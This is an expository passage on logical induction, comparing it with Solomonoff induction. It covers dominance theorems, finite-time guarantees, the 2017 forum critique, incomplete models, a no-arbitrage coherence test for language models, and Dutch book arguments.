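Suppose a logical inductor now gives a conjecture a probability of 30 per cent, and we ask it how likely the conjecture is if its own probability for it next year is above 95 per cent. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, its answer is at least about 95 per cent. It treats its later confidence as evidence that it will have found good reasons to believe the conjecture.

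A reasoner should not defer completely to its later beliefs, however. Let φ be true if and only if next year's price for φ is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so a reasoner who deferred to it would be wrong. The exact theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that a later price barely above p counts only a little. A logical inductor can then trust its later beliefs in ordinary cases and still expect to do better than them on paradoxical sentences like φ.

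### Limiting prices that dominate Solomonoff's mixture

The sentences in a market can also describe data. Add symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on to the language, none of which appears in any axiom, and read bn as "the nth bit is a 1". For a finite sequence x, let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the claim that the data begin with x. P∞(01), for example, is the limiting price of "not b1, and b2". If M is the universal semimeasure, then Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite sequence x,

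P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x).

This is dominance again, with C in place of a hypothesis's weight. The total log loss of P∞ exceeds that of M by at most log2(1/C) bits, which is ten bits if C is 1/1,024. Since M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable hypothesis by at most a constant, the same is true of P∞. The proof gives no value for C, so the number of extra bits could be very large. P∞'s values for x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 add up to its value for x, whereas M's can add up to less.

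The proof uses a series of traders, each with a dollar to spend, who look for sequences that the market underprices relative to M. They cannot compute M, but a program can approximate it from below, and an underestimate is good enough. One of these traders buys shares in a sequence only when the price is less than a twentieth of the current estimate of M. If the estimate is 1 per cent, the price must be below 0.05 cents, so 50 cents buys at least 1,000 shares. Under M's probabilities, those shares are worth at least 1,000 × 0.01 = $10 on average.

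If the average payoff is at least $10, some possible sequence of data pays at least $10. No axiom mentions the bits, so that sequence remains plausible forever, and on it the trader's worth is at least $9 after subtracting the dollar it spent. Other traders buy only at bigger discounts and can reach $99, $999 and so on.

If P∞ did not dominate M, each of these traders would find enough bargains. One could then combine them, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, into a single trader that exploits the market, much as the trading firm combines its members.

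### What strict domination adds

The reverse inequality fails because, for every constant C, some sequence σ satisfies P∞(σ) > C·M(σ). So P∞ strictly dominates M.

The proof uses a set of infinite sequences to which P∞ gives positive probability and M gives zero. With all programs numbered, a sequence belongs to the set if, for every n, its nth bit equals the output of program n whenever that output is 0 or 1. If program n outputs something else or never stops, the bit can be either. No program can compute a sequence in this set, because choosing the bits would require information about programs that may never finish.

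Yet a program can list the requirements by running all the programs side by side and adding "bn" or "not bn" whenever one of them outputs a 1 or a 0. These requirements are consistent, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them holding at once.

M cannot do the same. Suppose it gave the set a positive probability r. A program could start with finitely many opening strings that cover the set and have a total probability of at most 1.2r. To choose the nth bit, it would approximate M from below until it found a probability of at least 0.8r on longer strings that extend them, then take the bit with the larger share of this probability. If that bit broke a requirement, at least 0.4r would lie on strings outside the set, leaving at most 0.8r for the set, which contradicts its probability of r. So the program would never break a requirement, and it would compute a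 sequence that no program can compute.

This difference matters for reasoning about mathematics. Suppose each bit of a sequence stands for a sentence of arithmetic, and we try to obtain logical beliefs by conditioning on more and more of the axioms. Solomonoff's mixture M gives zero probability to the sequences that satisfy all the axioms, so the probability of the growing list approaches zero and the conditional probabilities may be unreliable. P∞ gives those sequences a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if we start with a logical inductor that has no axioms and condition its prices on the axioms of arithmetic, the result is a logical inductor for arithmetic.

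The same theorem applies to Wei Dai's example of aliens with a box that supposedly solves the halting problem. Let bn be the box's answer about program n. A program can list the sentences "bn if and only if program n stops", and they are consistent with arithmetic. P∞ therefore gives a positive probability to all of them being true together, whereas the universal prior gave the aliens' claim probability zero.

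### Why Putnam's argument still stands

All of this concerns P∞, which no program can compute. Putnam's argument already implies this, since no computable predictor dominates every computable hypothesis. Like P∞, Solomonoff's predictions are computable only in the limit.

A program can compute any day's prices, so using the prices on day n to predict the nth bit gives a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. A series of sentences like χ, one for each day's prices, carries out almost exactly this construction. A program with enough time to calculate the prices can predict every sentence without loss, but the market's own prices for the sentences on their respective days approach 50 cents, so the market loses about one bit per sentence forever.

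The price of each sentence does move to $0 or $1 after the deductive process has settled it. P∞ is therefore right about every sentence in the series, but this does not help anyone who needed a forecast before the sentence was settled. The domination theorem therefore does not refute Putnam's argument.

### Two future bits that must match

The daily prices have some advantages that nobody has proved for Solomonoff's mixture. Suppose a program can list pairs of future bits, and the axioms imply that the two bits in each pair are equal, though nobody can predict their common value. The market's prices for the two bits converge before either bit is known. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper bit, sell the more expensive one, and keep the difference once the deductive process had established that they match.

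After seeing enough pairs, Solomonoff's mixture will correctly predict the later bit of a new pair once it has seen the earlier one. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of the mixture learns a computable pattern in some of the bits, such as "every even-numbered bit is 1", even if the rest are unpredictable. No known theorem guarantees that the mixture gives both bits of a matching pair the same probability in advance, though it may well do so. The comparison somewhat favours the market, because the deductive process eventually confirms every match, while the mixture is given only the bits.

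A small example shows that such learning is not guaranteed. A mixture contains two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are random, and the second reverses this. The statement "all even-numbered bits are 0" starts with a probability of 1/2. If every bit is 0, the statement is true, but its probability just alternates between 1/3 and 1/2, because each hypothesis gains probability on the bits it predicts and loses the same amount on the others.

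Mixtures are also sensitive to hypotheses that predict some bits well and others badly. Suppose the even-numbered bits are all 1, the odd ones follow no computable pattern, and someone adds a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly with certainty. Each odd bit doubles its weight relative to a hypothesis that gives 0 and 1 equal probability there, so it soon largely determines the mixture's predictions. It can then assign a 90 per cent probability to the next even bit being 0. This mistake divides its relative weight by ten, but four more odd bits multiply it by sixteen, so it can repeat the mistake forever. The mixture's total loss stays low because it gains so much on the odd bits, but it never learns the simple pattern in the even ones.

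In a market, a trader only has to notice that one part of the market's beliefs is wrong. A trader who knows only that the even bits are 1 can buy them whenever they are cheap and profit every time, however much another trader earns on the odd bits. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences from Solomonoff's approach, in which each hypothesis in the mixture has to predict everything.

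### What does not follow

Gaifman inductivity fails, and Sawin and Demski's result shows that this is the price of being computable, non-dogmatic and coherent in the limit.

The consistency of arithmetic is an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to be nearly certain by day n that no proof with at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. But if arithmetic is consistent, its axioms do not prove its consistency, so by non-dogmatism the limiting price of the claim that no proof of any length does so stays below $1. Some plausible worlds contain a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is not an ordinary whole number, and the deductive process never rules them out. The inductor therefore becomes nearly certain of each specific case but remains unsure of the general claim. Many mathematicians might accept this, but it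 will not satisfy anyone who thinks that enough instances should settle a general claim.

The algorithm is plainly inefficient, given its running time. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest restricting the subject, using a collection of very fast traders, and approximating the prices, but say that only experiments can show whether this would work well.

Decision rationality fails because a logical inductor can't be directed to focus its computation on a chosen question. A person who cares about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might by contrast study claims that would imply or refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that queries a partly trained inductor to find out which other claims are relevant, but they call the idea speculative.

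"Logical Induction" also leaves open how logical inductors handle counterpossible questions. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly explain what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. After the theorem was proved, classical logic allowed any answer. An inductor's prices from before the proof probably contain reasonable answers, but no theorem guarantees this.

### Old evidence

Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. This is hard to explain with Bayes' rule, because an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis from the start and uses each piece of evidence as soon as it arrives, so it would already have taken Mercury's orbit into account before 1915. The philosophers Daniel Garber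 and Richard Jeffrey suspected that the solution was to give up logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, since Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the shift astronomers had already observed.

Logical inductors help a little because they keep finding new patterns in data they already have, so an old observation can affect their beliefs long after it arrives. But the criterion does not guarantee that a theory becomes more probable when someone shows that it explains a known fact. Once the deductive process has established the shift in Mercury's orbit, every plausible world includes the shift, so the process rules out no further worlds when it proves that general relativity implies it. Any increase in the theory's probability would have to come from traders who had learned that theories that explain known facts tend to do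 well.

The harder part of the problem is where new theories come from. Einstein needed years of work to find one, whereas the algorithm adds the next trader on its list each day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this invents theories by brute force.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Solomonoff's mixture | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A prior over programs | A condition on a market's prices |
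| Standard of comparison | Every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below | Every trader whose orders a program can write in polynomial time |
| Main guarantee | Total log loss within a constant of any computable predictor's | No such trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk |
| What a program can compute | Rising estimates of M, with no known margin of error | Exact prices for each day, but not their limit |
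| Predicting data in the limit | Dominates every computable hypothesis | Strictly dominates the mixture |
| Complete theories of arithmetic | Zero probability | Positive probability in the limit |
| Matching future bits | No known guarantee before either appears | Prices come together in advance |
| Arbitrary choice | The universal machine | The time limit for traders |

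## Checking what the criterion guarantees at finite times

Most theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually or in the limit. Someone judging an actual reasoner also needs guarantees that hold by a given day, and the criterion by itself provides none.

### Nonsense for a million days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero.

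The proof takes a trader that exploits one of the markets and adapts it to the other. After the last day on which the markets differ, the same orders earn the same profits, and earlier trades change the total by only a finite amount. The only complication is that a trader's later orders may still depend on old prices, so the proof writes those prices into the trader's program as fixed numbers. For example, suppose a trader's daily order for φ equals the price of φ on day 1, which was 50 cents in the original market and is zero in the ruined one. Unmodified, the trader would never buy anything in the ruined market, but with the original price in its program it still buys half a share a day.

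The theorem puts no limit on the number of days with bad probabilities. A program could give every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", a probability of zero for a million days, then switch to the logical induction algorithm's probabilities, and still meet the criterion. Provability induction, self-trust and all the other theorems would hold for it.

Conversely, a program that copied a logical inductor for a million days and then priced everything at zero forever would fail the criterion. Every finite record of prices is therefore the beginning of some market that meets the criterion and of another that does not, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether the market that produced it meets the criterion.

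Reading a market's program can help show whether it is a logical inductor, but no general method can decide this for every program. For any program M, we can build a market that uses the logical induction algorithm's prices on day n if M is still running after n steps, and prices everything at zero otherwise. This market is a logical inductor exactly when M never stops, so a general method would solve the halting problem. We can still prove that a particular algorithm meets the criterion, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for theirs.

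Rare errors can also make a market fail the criterion. Suppose a market behaves like a logical inductor except on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it prices everything at zero. It is wrong on only six of its first million days, while the earlier market, which passes, was wrong on all of them. The new market still fails because a trader can get a free share of "1 + 1 = 2" on each day it misprices, and these gains grow without limit.

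Learning theory already has definitions with this kind of tolerance. Svozil describes a model of Gold's in which a learner sees a growing sequence and keeps guessing which program generates it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer, even if it cannot tell when it has reached that point.

The tolerance is also useful in proofs. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, and early prices can push this ratio above 100 per cent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such values at 100 per cent. To prove that conditioning an inductor yields another inductor, they first correct the finitely many days on which the price of ψ was too low.

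### Why nobody can set a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for a logical inductor over arithmetic, no program can compute, for every theorem and every tolerance (say 1 cent), a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that tolerance of $1. We therefore can't repair the criterion by adding a deadline that a program could compute.

Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any tolerance, a deadline after which φ's price stays within that tolerance of $1 if φ is a theorem. It could then be used to decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a tolerance and a day after its deadline on which the price is too low. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1. If that limit is 97 cents, for example, the price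 is below 99 cents on some day after the deadline for a 1-cent tolerance, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can compute these deadlines.

This result counts less against the criterion because it also applies to a reasoner who simply waits for proofs. No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by checking every proof up to that bound, which is impossible. The same obstacle would affect any rival criterion that required a reasoner to eventually become certain of all theorems and of nothing else.

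Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle. They leave measuring it as an open problem.

### The objection of 2017

In 2017 a critic posting as IAFF User 240, on a forum for research on idealised agents, argued that the definition of exploitation was too weak, which is a separate complaint from the algorithm being impractical. According to the critic, the criterion depends only on whether the market ever closes an opportunity for a trader to make unlimited profits, not on how quickly it does so. On this view, we can conclude nothing about how something behaves at any finite time from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

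The critic added that the guarantee holds for each trader separately, not for all of them together. Suppose a market learns the kth pattern on an endless list on day 10^k. It eventually learns every pattern, but by day one million it has learned only six. This is pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a single day by which the market had learned every pattern. In the logical induction algorithm, only n traders have joined by day n, so the trader that bets on the pattern we care about may not yet have any effect on prices.

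To show how little convergence can mean, the critic compared two ways of solving x² = 2. Newton's method starts from 1 and gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.41422, which is within a few millionths of the answer. The other method, which the critic said is "just trolling you", tries all fractions in an arbitrary order. It too will eventually try fractions as close as you like to the answer.

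Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked out a similar construction for forecasting observations, replied that no learner can offer a uniform guarantee. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a billion days, no learner can tell them apart before then. How fast a Bayesian reasoner learns also depends on the probability it first gave the right hypothesis. Kosoy rejected the comparison with fractions, because it is obvious that some method finds the root of an equation, but it was far from obvious that a computable reasoner could meet the criterion at all. Kosoy agreed that the criterion is in a sense too weak on its own, and expected the construction to have stronger properties that nobody had yet proved.

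Another participant was less hopeful, and compared logical induction to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem that provably has no polynomial-time solution. Computer scientists take a polynomial-time algorithm as a good sign because such algorithms often turn out to be usable. They have no such reason for optimism about the exponential-time algorithm. This participant thought logical induction was in a worse position still, because nobody can compute how long to wait.

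### How many mistakes a trader can profit from

Kosoy then pointed out that the construction does give a guarantee at every finite time, since its proof limits how much each trader can win. Kosoy stated the limit for the forecasting version, and the logical induction algorithm has a similar one, because the trading firm can lose at most $2 and gain at most $1. Counting all the copies of a trader whose budgets never restrict it gives half the limit that follows from a single copy. If trader k never loses as much as b dollars, it can win at most

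3 × 2^(k+b−1) dollars

after it joins the firm.

For the patient theorem buyer, b is 1. In third place on the list, it can win at most $24, so it can make at most 60 purchases at 60 cents each.

The limit doubles with every place on the list, but it can still be useful for traders further down because they can reinvest. Suppose a buyer starts with a dollar and puts all its money into each purchase. At 60 cents a share, each proof multiplies its money by 5/3. It can lose its dollar but never $2, so b is 2, and its winnings reach the limit after far fewer purchases than if it didn't reinvest.

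| Place on the list | Most purchases at 60 cents, one share at a time | Most purchases at 60 cents, reinvesting |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 60 | 7 |
| 20th | 7,864,320 | 30 |
| 100th | about 10^31 | 139 |

Kosoy had this kind of guarantee in mind when comparing the result with online learning, the study of predictors that learn as data arrive. A typical theorem in that field bounds the number of mistakes, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of one over a hypothesis's weight. The reinvesting buyer gives the market a bound of the same form.

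Kosoy noted that this limits something like the number of mistakes, not the time to convergence. The difference is large when proofs are slow. If the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 2^n, a patient buyer that joins on day 3 buys on days 3, 8 and 256, then waits until day 2^256, which is about 10^77. On that schedule, a limit of seven purchases gives no useful limit on the time to convergence. While the buyer waits, the market can also misprice any number of other theorems without adding to the count.

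The number of purchases also depends on the traders' weights. If the list runs through programs in order of length, a 30-bit program may appear around the billionth place, and its reinvesting buyer could then make about 1.5 billion purchases. Kosoy mentioned giving a trader with an L-bit program a weight of 2^-L, as Solomonoff did for hypotheses, which would limit the same buyer to 44 purchases.

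### Stopping the list early

Kosoy noted that if the algorithm stops adding traders after the first N, the market keeps its guarantee against those N. The market needs only one suitable trader for its prices on a particular series of theorems to come within a given tolerance of $1, so they still do if that trader is among the first N.

The critic answered that the theorems in "Logical Induction" assume all efficiently computable traders are included, so someone who stops at N has to work out again which results survive. Only finitely many of the infinitely many properties that follow from the full criterion would remain. The critic added that if the algorithm stopped adding traders after some unimaginably large number, it would no longer meet the criterion, yet nobody alive would ever see its output change. The critic argued that the method for combining traders is what helps at finite times,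 and would have been just as optimistic about that method without the theorems. This seems right to me about the theorems as stated, though the winnings limit is itself a result about the method.

By the end, the two agreed on much. The critic accepted that the criterion together with "something else" might pick out a promising class of algorithms, and asked what that something else would be.

One candidate is to fix a list of traders and require that none ever wins more than 3 × 2^(k+b−1) dollars after joining. The logical induction algorithm meets this condition, and a finite record can show that another market does not. For example, suppose a market prices everything at zero for a million days, and the third trader on the list joins on day 3 and collects a free share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day. By day 27 it has won $25, exceeding its limit of $24. No finite record can show that a market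 meets the condition, since a trader might still exceed its limit later, but finite evidence cannot prove a scientific theory either.

### A fair comparison with Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's loss bound for a hypothesis of weight w is log2(1/w) bits, and it holds at every finite time. The next symbol settles each prediction, so there is no need to wait for a proof.

However, the number can be arbitrarily large. A semimeasure can give nearly all its weight to the hypothesis that every symbol is a coin toss, spread the remaining 2^-1,000,000 over all hypotheses in Solomonoff's way, and still be universal. If the data consist only of 1s, it will predict them as if they were coin tosses for about the first million symbols. We therefore learn as little about a predictor's first million predictions from knowing that it uses a universal semimeasure as we learn about a market's from knowing that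 it is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept constants of this kind in their theorems. For example, they prove that the limiting price of any sentence that the axioms do not refute is at least C × 2^-κ, where κ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. Choosing another universal machine changes only the constant C, and the theorem gives no positive lower bound on C.

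The two definitions allow different early errors. A universal semimeasure may be badly wrong for a long time, but it can never give probability zero to a sequence that might occur, because it would then fail to dominate the hypotheses that allow the sequence. A logical inductor, by contrast, can be completely certain and wrong on any finite number of days.

In both theories, a useful finite-time guarantee is specific to a predictor with particular weights. Solomonoff's theory includes the weights in its definition, so the guarantee follows from the definition. In logical induction, the weights appear only in the algorithm, not in the criterion. However, Solomonoff's bound applies only to uncomputable predictions.

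### The length of a day

The word "day" has no fixed meaning in the criterion. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves that an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on form a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit.

The new market's days are far enough apart for a polynomial-time trader in the original market to imitate any exponential-time trader in the new one. On the nth day of the new market, which is day 2^(2^n) of the original, an exponential-time trader may take up to c × 2^(n^c) steps, for some fixed c. If c is 3 and n is 10, it may take up to 3 × 2^1000 steps, while the day number in the original market is 2^1024. The gap then widens as n increases, because 2^n grows faster than n³.

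The new market thus passes a harder test using only the original market's prices, sampled less often. Its tenth day is day 2^1024 of the original market, a number with 309 digits. Requiring protection against more powerful traders therefore does not make a reasoner learn sooner, since a market can meet the stronger requirement by taking longer to compute each day's prices.

### Restricting the criterion to simple traders

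A 2026 proposal begins with the opposite complaint, that the criterion is too strong. Any algorithm that meets it must eventually take account of every efficiently computable trader. The algorithm can give a trader a tiny weight but cannot leave that trader out, because a tiny fraction of unlimited winnings is still unlimited. That makes it hard to see how a practical program could approximate a logical inductor.

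The complaint also concerns what an inductor has to learn. A good reasoner should notice that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3. The binary digits of π show no known pattern, so a sensible person who has not computed the nth digit gives it a probability of 1/2 of being 1. But a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n, so some trader has it on day n, and the inductor has to learn to price it correctly by then. The proposal calls this an absurdly high standard for a reasoner with limited resources. It is not so absurd for a single digit, since an inductor spends more than polynomial time on each day's prices and could compute the digit itself. The standard is demanding because the inductor has to match every such calculation that any program might make.

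The suggested remedy is to protect the reasoner only against traders that are simple by some measure, such as program length, and to list the simplest first. Nobody has yet turned this into an exact criterion. If "simple" means having a program of at most L bits, there are fewer than 2^(L+1) such programs, and the remedy amounts to Kosoy's shortened list.

If the list of traders is finite, one limit can cover them all. Suppose there are 1,000 traders with equal weights and budgets of $2 each. The firm can still lose at most $2 and gain at most $1, so no trader that stays within its budget can win more than $3,000. Any reinvesting buyer on the list could then make at most 15 purchases at 60 cents. This meets the critic's demand for a guarantee that holds for all the traders at once.

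The guarantee at finite times holds only because of the dollar limit on profits. If the criterion only forbids unlimited profits, a market can set nonsensical prices for a million days and still satisfy it, even against a single trader. Satisfying the criterion against a shorter list of traders also proves less, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge for markets built from linear-time traders.

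The standard definition has not changed. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still states the criterion in its original form, without specifying amounts for the risk or the profit.

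## Whether a criterion is a better starting point than a prior

Solomonoff began with a prior and Garrabrant and colleagues began with a criterion, but each theory contains much of the other's approach. Dominance is a criterion because any predictor either meets it or fails it, regardless of how the predictor works internally. For example, any mixture that gives positive weight to the fair coin, "always 1" and the alternating hypothesis dominates all three. Someone could state the dominance condition first, without mentioning a prior, and then use a mixture to prove that some predictor meets it.

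Dominance also limits how much a bettor can win. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, believes "always 1", and stakes everything on a 1 each time, at the mixture's odds. With its original weights, the mixture gives 1111 a probability of 0.28125, so after four 1s the bettor has 1/0.28125 dollars, or about $3.56. If the 1s continue forever, the money approaches $4 without reaching it. In general, a bettor who follows a hypothesis μ by the Kelly rule has μ(x)/M(x) dollars after the sequence x. Dominance means that M(x) is always at least cμ(x) for some fixed c > 0, so the bettor never has more than 1/c dollars. The bettor can lose at most a dollar and has a limit on winnings, which is close to the condition that the logical induction criterion places on traders. Dominance is stricter in one respect, because the same cap has to hold for all possible data, while a logical inductor only has to keep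 each trader's winnings finite in the market that actually develops.

The logical induction algorithm contains something like a prior, since it gives every trader a weight before any evidence arrives. In the 2017 forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested favouring simple traders, as Solomonoff favoured short programs, but added that someone who knows the field well can choose some other order. With Solomonoff's mixture, switching to a different universal machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. Kosoy did not know whether anything similar holds for logical inductors, because translating a trader from one machine to another also changes how long it runs.

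The weights in a mixture, however, are credences in rival accounts of the same data, while a trader's weight is more like a sum of money given to a tactic, and any number of tactics can succeed together.

### Hypotheses that cover part of the data

Solomonoff's hypotheses must predict every symbol, but most scientific theories cover only part of what we observe. Kepler's laws, for example, predict where Mars will be next year but not the weather. A trader in logical induction can likewise bet on some sentences and ignore the rest.

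*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) builds a theory of forecasting around such partial claims. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, and it holds if the true distribution is in the set. The set must contain every average of its members. One example covers all sequences in which the bits come in pairs and the second bit of each pair repeats the first, without restricting how the first bits arise. Another describes a faulty sensor with three possible readings, 0, 1 and 2. Three times in ten it gives a uniformly random reading, so each reading must have a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring.

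Kosoy's method gives each incomplete model some gamblers who make money on average whenever the model holds and the forecasts violate it. Suppose the forecaster gives the reading 0 a probability of only 4 per cent. A gambler then buys shares in it at 4 cents. If the model holds, the shares are worth at least 10 cents on average, so the gambler gains at least 6 cents on each. When all three prices are at least 10 cents, the gambler does nothing. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are forecasts against which the gamblers as a whole cannot profit, and this limits what each of them can win.

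Kosoy proves that, for any list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that holds. This is true even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything about the data that those models leave open. In the example of paired bits, the forecaster's probability that a future pair will match approaches 1 before either bit of the pair appears. Nobody has proved this for Solomonoff's mixture. The theorem doesn't cover how much computation the forecasts require.

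Partial hypotheses also avoid much repetition. If there are ten patterns, each about a different part of the data, and any of them may or may not hold, ten gamblers are enough to cover them, whereas a mixture needs a separate hypothesis for each of the 1,024 combinations. Each of those hypotheses must also fill in the rest of the data somehow, and if the rest follows no computable rule, none of them is true.

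This advantage comes from using bettors instead of complete hypotheses, and we can get some of it without starting from a criterion. Machine learning has long had methods for "sleeping experts", who make predictions at some times and sit out the others. Kosoy notes that these methods already cover the paired bits if we only care about the next bit. They do not cover experts who know one property of the next observation, such as that it will be an odd number.

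### Judging reasoners that nobody built to pass

Abram Demski, who worked on logical uncertainty at MIRI, recalls that the logical induction criterion came first and the algorithm soon after. Without the criterion, Demski says, the algorithm would have had a long, disorganised list of attractive properties, and people would rightly have asked what those properties had in common.

Separating the standard from the algorithm also makes it easier to change one and keep the other. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest hiding the prices from traders and letting them draw random truth values for sentences according to the market's probabilities. The criterion would then require that traders almost surely fail to exploit the market.

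A criterion can also test a reasoner whose workings nobody understands. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies such a test to language models. Each trader may combine at most k logically related claims and stake at most one dollar in total. A model passes to degree (k, ε) if no such trader can guarantee a profit above ε dollars.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 70 per cent and its negation 45 per cent. A trader who sells half a share of each collects 57.5 cents and pays out 50, for a sure profit of 7.5 cents. The model is also 7.5 points from coherence, because the smallest correction that makes the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent lowers each by 7.5 points. Dragonevskiy uses a known theorem that the sure profit and the distance from coherence always agree. For a fixed k, checking a model takes polynomial time, but checking full coherence is NP-complete,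 so nobody expects a fast general method.

The models were small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their answers were nearly coherent when all the questions had the same format. But traders who compared answers across formats, or claims with their negations, could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. A test based on Solomonoff's prior would have to compare the model's losses with those of a predictor that nobody can compute.

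### Reasoners that pass and still disagree

Reasoners who satisfy the same criterion may still disagree with each other. Two logical inductors over the same axioms agree in the limit about everything the axioms prove or refute. On a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, one may settle on a price of 20 cents and the other on 80, depending on which traders their algorithms give the most money. No trader can profit from the difference, because each trades in only one of the two markets. Demski adds that neither inductor has to treat the other as a good reasoner about such sentences, even if the other has thought for far longer.

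A reasoner may also meet the criterion by giving uninformative probabilities. Dragonevskiy trained a model to resist the traders and reduced their profits from negations about a hundredfold, but half the training runs produced a model whose probabilities carried almost no information. A model that answers "50 per cent" to every question is perfectly safe from a trader who can only trade claims against their negations. Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved this without reducing accuracy on the task. A different problem appeared at 7 billion parameters, where the model was almost perfectly coherent but also almost certain of most of its answers.

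Logical inductors avoid this kind of emptiness because the deductive process settles some of the bets. A market that priced every theorem at 50 cents would keep losing money to a trader who bought theorems and waited for them to be proved. So the critics need some of the answers as well as the logical relations between claims, but they have only the relations on questions that nobody ever settles.

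I would not count the disagreement itself heavily against criteria. Starting from a prior gives a single answer to every question, but different people may choose different priors. Two users of Solomonoff induction with different universal machines can also give very different forecasts for a long time. A criterion makes the remaining freedom to choose credences visible, but by starting from one we give up the hope that a definition of good reasoning will tell us which credence is correct.

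### Which bets count

Whoever writes a criterion decides which bets the critics may make, and that choice can determine who counts as irrational. In Dragonevskiy's example, half of a body of text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. Each has a recognisable style, and a question phrased in the first author's style has a 70 per cent chance of coming from that author. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70 per cent when the question is in the first author's style and 30 per cent when it is in the second's. A trader can buy a share in the claim at 30 cents in the second style, sell one at 70 cents in the first, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

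Both numbers are exactly right as predictions of the text that comes next. They are a mistake only if the two phrasings express the same question, which the person running the test has to decide. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap between them, because the training rewards it.

Even the notion of a sure loss depends on which possible worlds we count. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani examines what it means for a loss to be "guaranteed". This usually means that the bets lose in every possible world, but philosophers understand possible worlds in different ways. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on a standard view of names, this could not have been otherwise. Someone who has never heard of Blair and gives the identity a credence of 0.2 is then open to a guaranteed loss. If we instead count every world that fits what this person knows, the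 loss may not be guaranteed.

On another reading, we count only worlds in which people have the credences they actually have. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.5, but they are only 90 per cent sure that it is. They will sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if their credence in rain is 0.5, and so lose 10 cents in every world we count. On this reading, then, it is irrational to be unsure of one's own credences. Mahtani considers combining the readings, accepting all of them, or choosing one as correct, and finds problems with each option. She concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality.

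The logical induction criterion specifies that only plausible worlds count. That makes its theorems precise, but it does not show that a reasoner ought to care about these worlds. The best reason for choosing them is that the other ways of valuing a trader's shares work badly. This is a sensible way to choose a definition, though it relies on views we already hold about good reasoning.

### Prudence and accuracy

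Even if we agree on the bets, a reasoner who loses them may only be imprudent, and someone who never bets loses nothing. Some philosophers have therefore imagined situations in which a person must announce odds and accept any bet at those odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not enough, because announcing incoherent odds may be advantageous if the opponent seems likely to choose bets that guarantee the person a gain. Even when announcing incoherent odds would be foolish, it may still be reasonable to have the corresponding beliefs, since a person can announce odds that don't match their beliefs.

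A logical inductor is forced to bet by definition, because it has to trade with everyone at its own prices. Its defenders can reply that the money is a way to find errors. If a trader keeps winning, the reasoner has missed a pattern that an efficient program can detect. The resulting theorems are mostly about belief. Under provability induction, for instance, the reasoner comes to believe theorems in a timely way, which would be useful even without money. The reply works less well for non-dogmatism, because the trader's profit is never realized and no one ever discovers an error.

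Another approach, which James Joyce took in 1998, argues from accuracy instead of bets. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. The person who gives both rain and no rain a credence of 0.6 scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is more accurate in both cases. So this person has a reason to change their credences that does not depend on betting.

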